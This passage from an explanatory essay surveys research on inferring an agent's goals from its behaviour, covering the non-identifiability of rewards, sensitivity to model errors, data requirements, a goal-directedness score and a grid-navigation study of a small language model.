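They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order in which questions are asked. This argument about complexity is a conjecture, and the inability to distinguish a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on it. That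 result does require a programming language in which the operations above are short.

All the explanations give the same predictions about the worker in the environments the policy covers, but an assistant would remove the barrier under the first explanation and leave it alone under the second. Without any assumption about the planner, any choice the assistant makes could lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice would.

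Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable that don't come from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Several methods in the earlier cases rely on them. For example, Reddy and colleagues assumed that players wanted to complete the tasks they had been given, and used this to estimate what the players believed.

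The weak assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to dismiss the idea that the worker hates coffee. It is harder to decide whether she forgets the barrier or likes the walk, and an assistant has to get such details right.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward. They ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

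### Small errors in the assumed model

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that the effect depends on the kind of error. A wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, while a wrong value of β is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

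Suppose a person repeatedly decides whether to pay 89 now for a benefit of 100 one step later. With γ = 0.9, the benefit is worth 90 now, so the deal is worth 1 and the person accepts it 73% of the time at β = 1. An observer who knows the cost but assumes γ = 0.92 concludes that the benefit is 97.8, because 0.92 × 97.8 = 90. This estimate is only about 2% too low, but an assistant that combines it with the person's real discount factor values the deal at 0.9 × 97.8 − 89, or about −1, and turns it down.

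The same arithmetic applies if 0.9 is the probability that the benefit arrives and the observer thinks it is 0.92. In both cases, large rewards nearly cancel, so a small error upsets the balance. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the inference goes badly wrong for some rewards. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. With either error, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward differs from the true one by less than 0.5, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

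They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can have the same effect. Someone who accepts the deal 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who accepts it 49.9% of the time, but the first slightly favours it and the second slightly opposes it. Their scale does not measure how strong a preference is, so these two people count as opposites. In practice, a wrong guess about somebody who barely cares does that person little harm.

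These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but they don't show that typical inferences are far off. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour produced large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A worst-case theorem alone would give no reason to expect this improvement.

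Restricting the class of possible goals can also help. The difficult cases require rewards with large parts that nearly cancel, so an observer who excludes such rewards may avoid the problem. The taxi model used a similar restriction, describing preferences with 22 features of roads and turns. But the class has to include the true reward. Barnes and colleagues' model could not represent a mislabelled road, so it inferred that drivers were attracted to a gate.

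### Predicting agents in new settings

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and they derive bounds on its behaviour in the new environment. The bounds are a theoretical limit on what an observer can predict from behavioural data alone.

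If an agent has only seen mazes that contain a red cross, and always goes to the cross, it may be attracted to red things, to crosses or only to red crosses. Its behaviour in those mazes fits all three goals, so it cannot reveal which one the agent has, even though the three goals predict different behaviour in a maze with a red ring and a black cross.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects placed in mazes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Boltzmann-rational formula to fit a score for each object to the choices in three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

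Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents that had trained on one object and then on another remained attracted to features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. Two agents that perform the same final task equally well may therefore behave differently in a new maze if their earlier training differed. Brown and Young's model, which simulates this training with a few adjustable preferences, predicted the choices well from the training history. For artificial agents, an observer can therefore use the training record to choose between goals that fit the observed behaviour equally well. The agents and mazes were deliberately simple, so it is unclear how well this would work for larger systems.

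### How much data an observer needs

Behaviour is consistent with many possible rewards, so some researchers try to estimate the whole set. Cao and colleagues' formula suggests a method in which the observer counts how often the agent takes each action and where each action leads, then puts the resulting estimates of π and p into the formula. Each choice of v gives one reward in the estimated set.

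The formula uses ln π(a | s), which is hard to estimate for rare actions. To get a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs about 60 visits to a state for an action the agent takes 62% of the time, but about 9,900 for one it takes 1% of the time. The observer therefore learns most slowly about the options the agent most dislikes. If the agent always takes the best action, the observer learns only that the others are no better, and each could be worse by any amount.

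The observer also needs to know where the untaken actions would have led, which the demonstrations don't show. It can find out by exploring the environment. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) developed an algorithm for this in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm tracks which rewards are still plausible and explores where more data would narrow them down most.

One inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that explores its environment has a proven limit on how much exploration it needs. In the worst case, it needs about as much data as a learner with a simulator that can jump to any state and try any action, even though the algorithm has to travel to each state. A second bound depends on the problem and is lower when the best actions are much better than the alternatives. In bounds of this type, halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as much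 data.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* that estimating the full set becomes impractical when there are very many states, even in linear Markov decision processes. They propose scoring any candidate reward by how much less the demonstrator would earn under it than the best possible policy would. Suppose the worker starts at her desk, goes to the kitchen and stays there, with γ = 0.5. If she were paid 1 for every step that begins at her desk, she would earn 1 in total, but staying at her desk would have earned her 2, so that reward has a loss of 1. The reward for being in the kitchen has a loss of 0.

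Their method first explores without a reward, then uses the data to score possible rewards once demonstrations arrive. In linear Markov decision processes, the amount of exploration it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. With an ordinary list of states, it grows in proportion to the number of actions, the square of the number of states and the cube of the episode length. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

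They also prove that the same worst-case rate applies to Jin and colleagues' problem of preparing for any later reward. One round of exploration can therefore serve an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will receive a reward to pursue or demonstrations to interpret. Wantlin and colleagues' consistency result assumes optimal policies, so it doesn't establish how much practice is enough.

More data reduces the uncertainty about which rewards are consistent with the worker's behaviour, but it doesn't narrow them to one. The zero reward also gives the worker a loss of 0, however long the observer explores.

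### Measuring whether there is a goal

So far the observer has assumed that the agent has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any system's behaviour is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, although the combination may be trivial. A rock, for instance, is optimal for a goal that it achieves whatever it does. In their basic framework, a goal and beliefs can rule out every other behaviour as suboptimal only if the system doesn't act randomly. If an agent can do equally well by turning left or right, then tossing a coin is optimal, but so is always turning left.

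MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how much better than chance an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward.) The observer predicts with the soft-optimal policy from the causal-entropy model and picks whichever β works best. If the agent has k actions to choose from at each step, the score is

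max over β of E[Σₜ (ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k))]

Their main example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation is:

1. The soft-optimal policy goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. The best prediction matches the mouse's 80%, which requires β = ln 2, or 0.69.
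3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability approaches 0 as the observer increases β. The mouse's score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

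Choosing the best β makes the score independent of the units of utility. If β were fixed at 1, the log probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13. Doubling the value of the cheese would change it to −0.018, even though the mouse would behave the same way.

β can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 as well. The score measures how closely behaviour is connected to the cheese, and it deliberately ignores whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than random would separate the two. That is itself a normative assumption, because it treats getting less cheese as evidence of not wanting it.

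If the utility function is unknown, the observer searches a class of functions for the one with the highest score. The search raises β when the agent earns more utility than the model predicts and lowers it when the agent earns less, much as Ziebart and colleagues adjusted the weights for road features. It adjusts the utility function in a similar way. If a neural network represents the utility, the search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest score.

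### Tests and limits of the score

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made a good policy choose more of its actions at random, the score fell towards zero for both the true reward and the best utility function they could find.

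Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best utility function stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than its actual reward did. A goal can therefore score highly even if it differs from the one used in training.

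The score also can't always distinguish an agent's final goal from a step towards it. If the worker's movements affect whether she gets coffee only through whether she reaches the kitchen, she will score at least as highly for reaching the kitchen as for getting coffee. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because an observer can find signs of a distant goal by looking at nearer ones, but it is a disadvantage if the observer wants to know which of the two she values. The same difficulty arose with Ramachandran and Amir's expert, which might have valued s₁ itself or used it to reach other states.

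The score also depends on which variables the utility can include. If the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the agent could want to do whatever it does. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, and restricting the utility to states is one way to exclude it. For the same reason, scoring a language model using a utility over the text it produces would mean little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about.

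In practice, the observer also has to be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour aren't enough, and the calculation may be too slow for large problems. The score depends on where the agent spends its time, so two agents that differ only in their first move can end up in different places and get very different scores.

These methods also require someone to specify which part of the world is the agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried to remove this requirement. Their system watched a grid containing a trained agent and a randomly moving decoy, without being told which was which. It started from the network of an agent trained on a different game and learned to imitate the trained agent despite the decoy. The test used one small grid and one decoy. The system also assumes that other agents work roughly as it does, which is another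 normative assumption.

### Testing a language model agent

A low score for goal-directedness might mean that an agent has no goal, or that it has one but isn't good at reaching it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a language model to help separate these explanations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through grids described in text towards a goal square.

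The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from about 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on harder 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

The researchers also placed keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In a third test, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games, but an observer who saw only these runs might reasonably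 infer that it wanted keys.

A small neural network was trained to read the contents of every square from the model's internal activity, to find out what the model represented about each grid. The decoded maps were right for roughly 70% of squares. They usually put the agent and the goal close to their true positions but showed walls poorly.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They concluded that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Reddy and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people who misunderstood a game's physics, but they inferred beliefs from actions instead of reading them from inside the agent.

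The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. In most conditions, the model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often than with the decoded one, which would be surprising if the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square, and the agreement did improve when they allowed several likely positions.

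The researchers also tried to change the model's choices by altering its internal activity as if the agent or the goal had moved. Altering a single layer at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers, either at the part of the text that described the grid or immediately before the answer. The decoded maps contain information about the grid, but it isn't yet clear that the model uses it to choose its moves.
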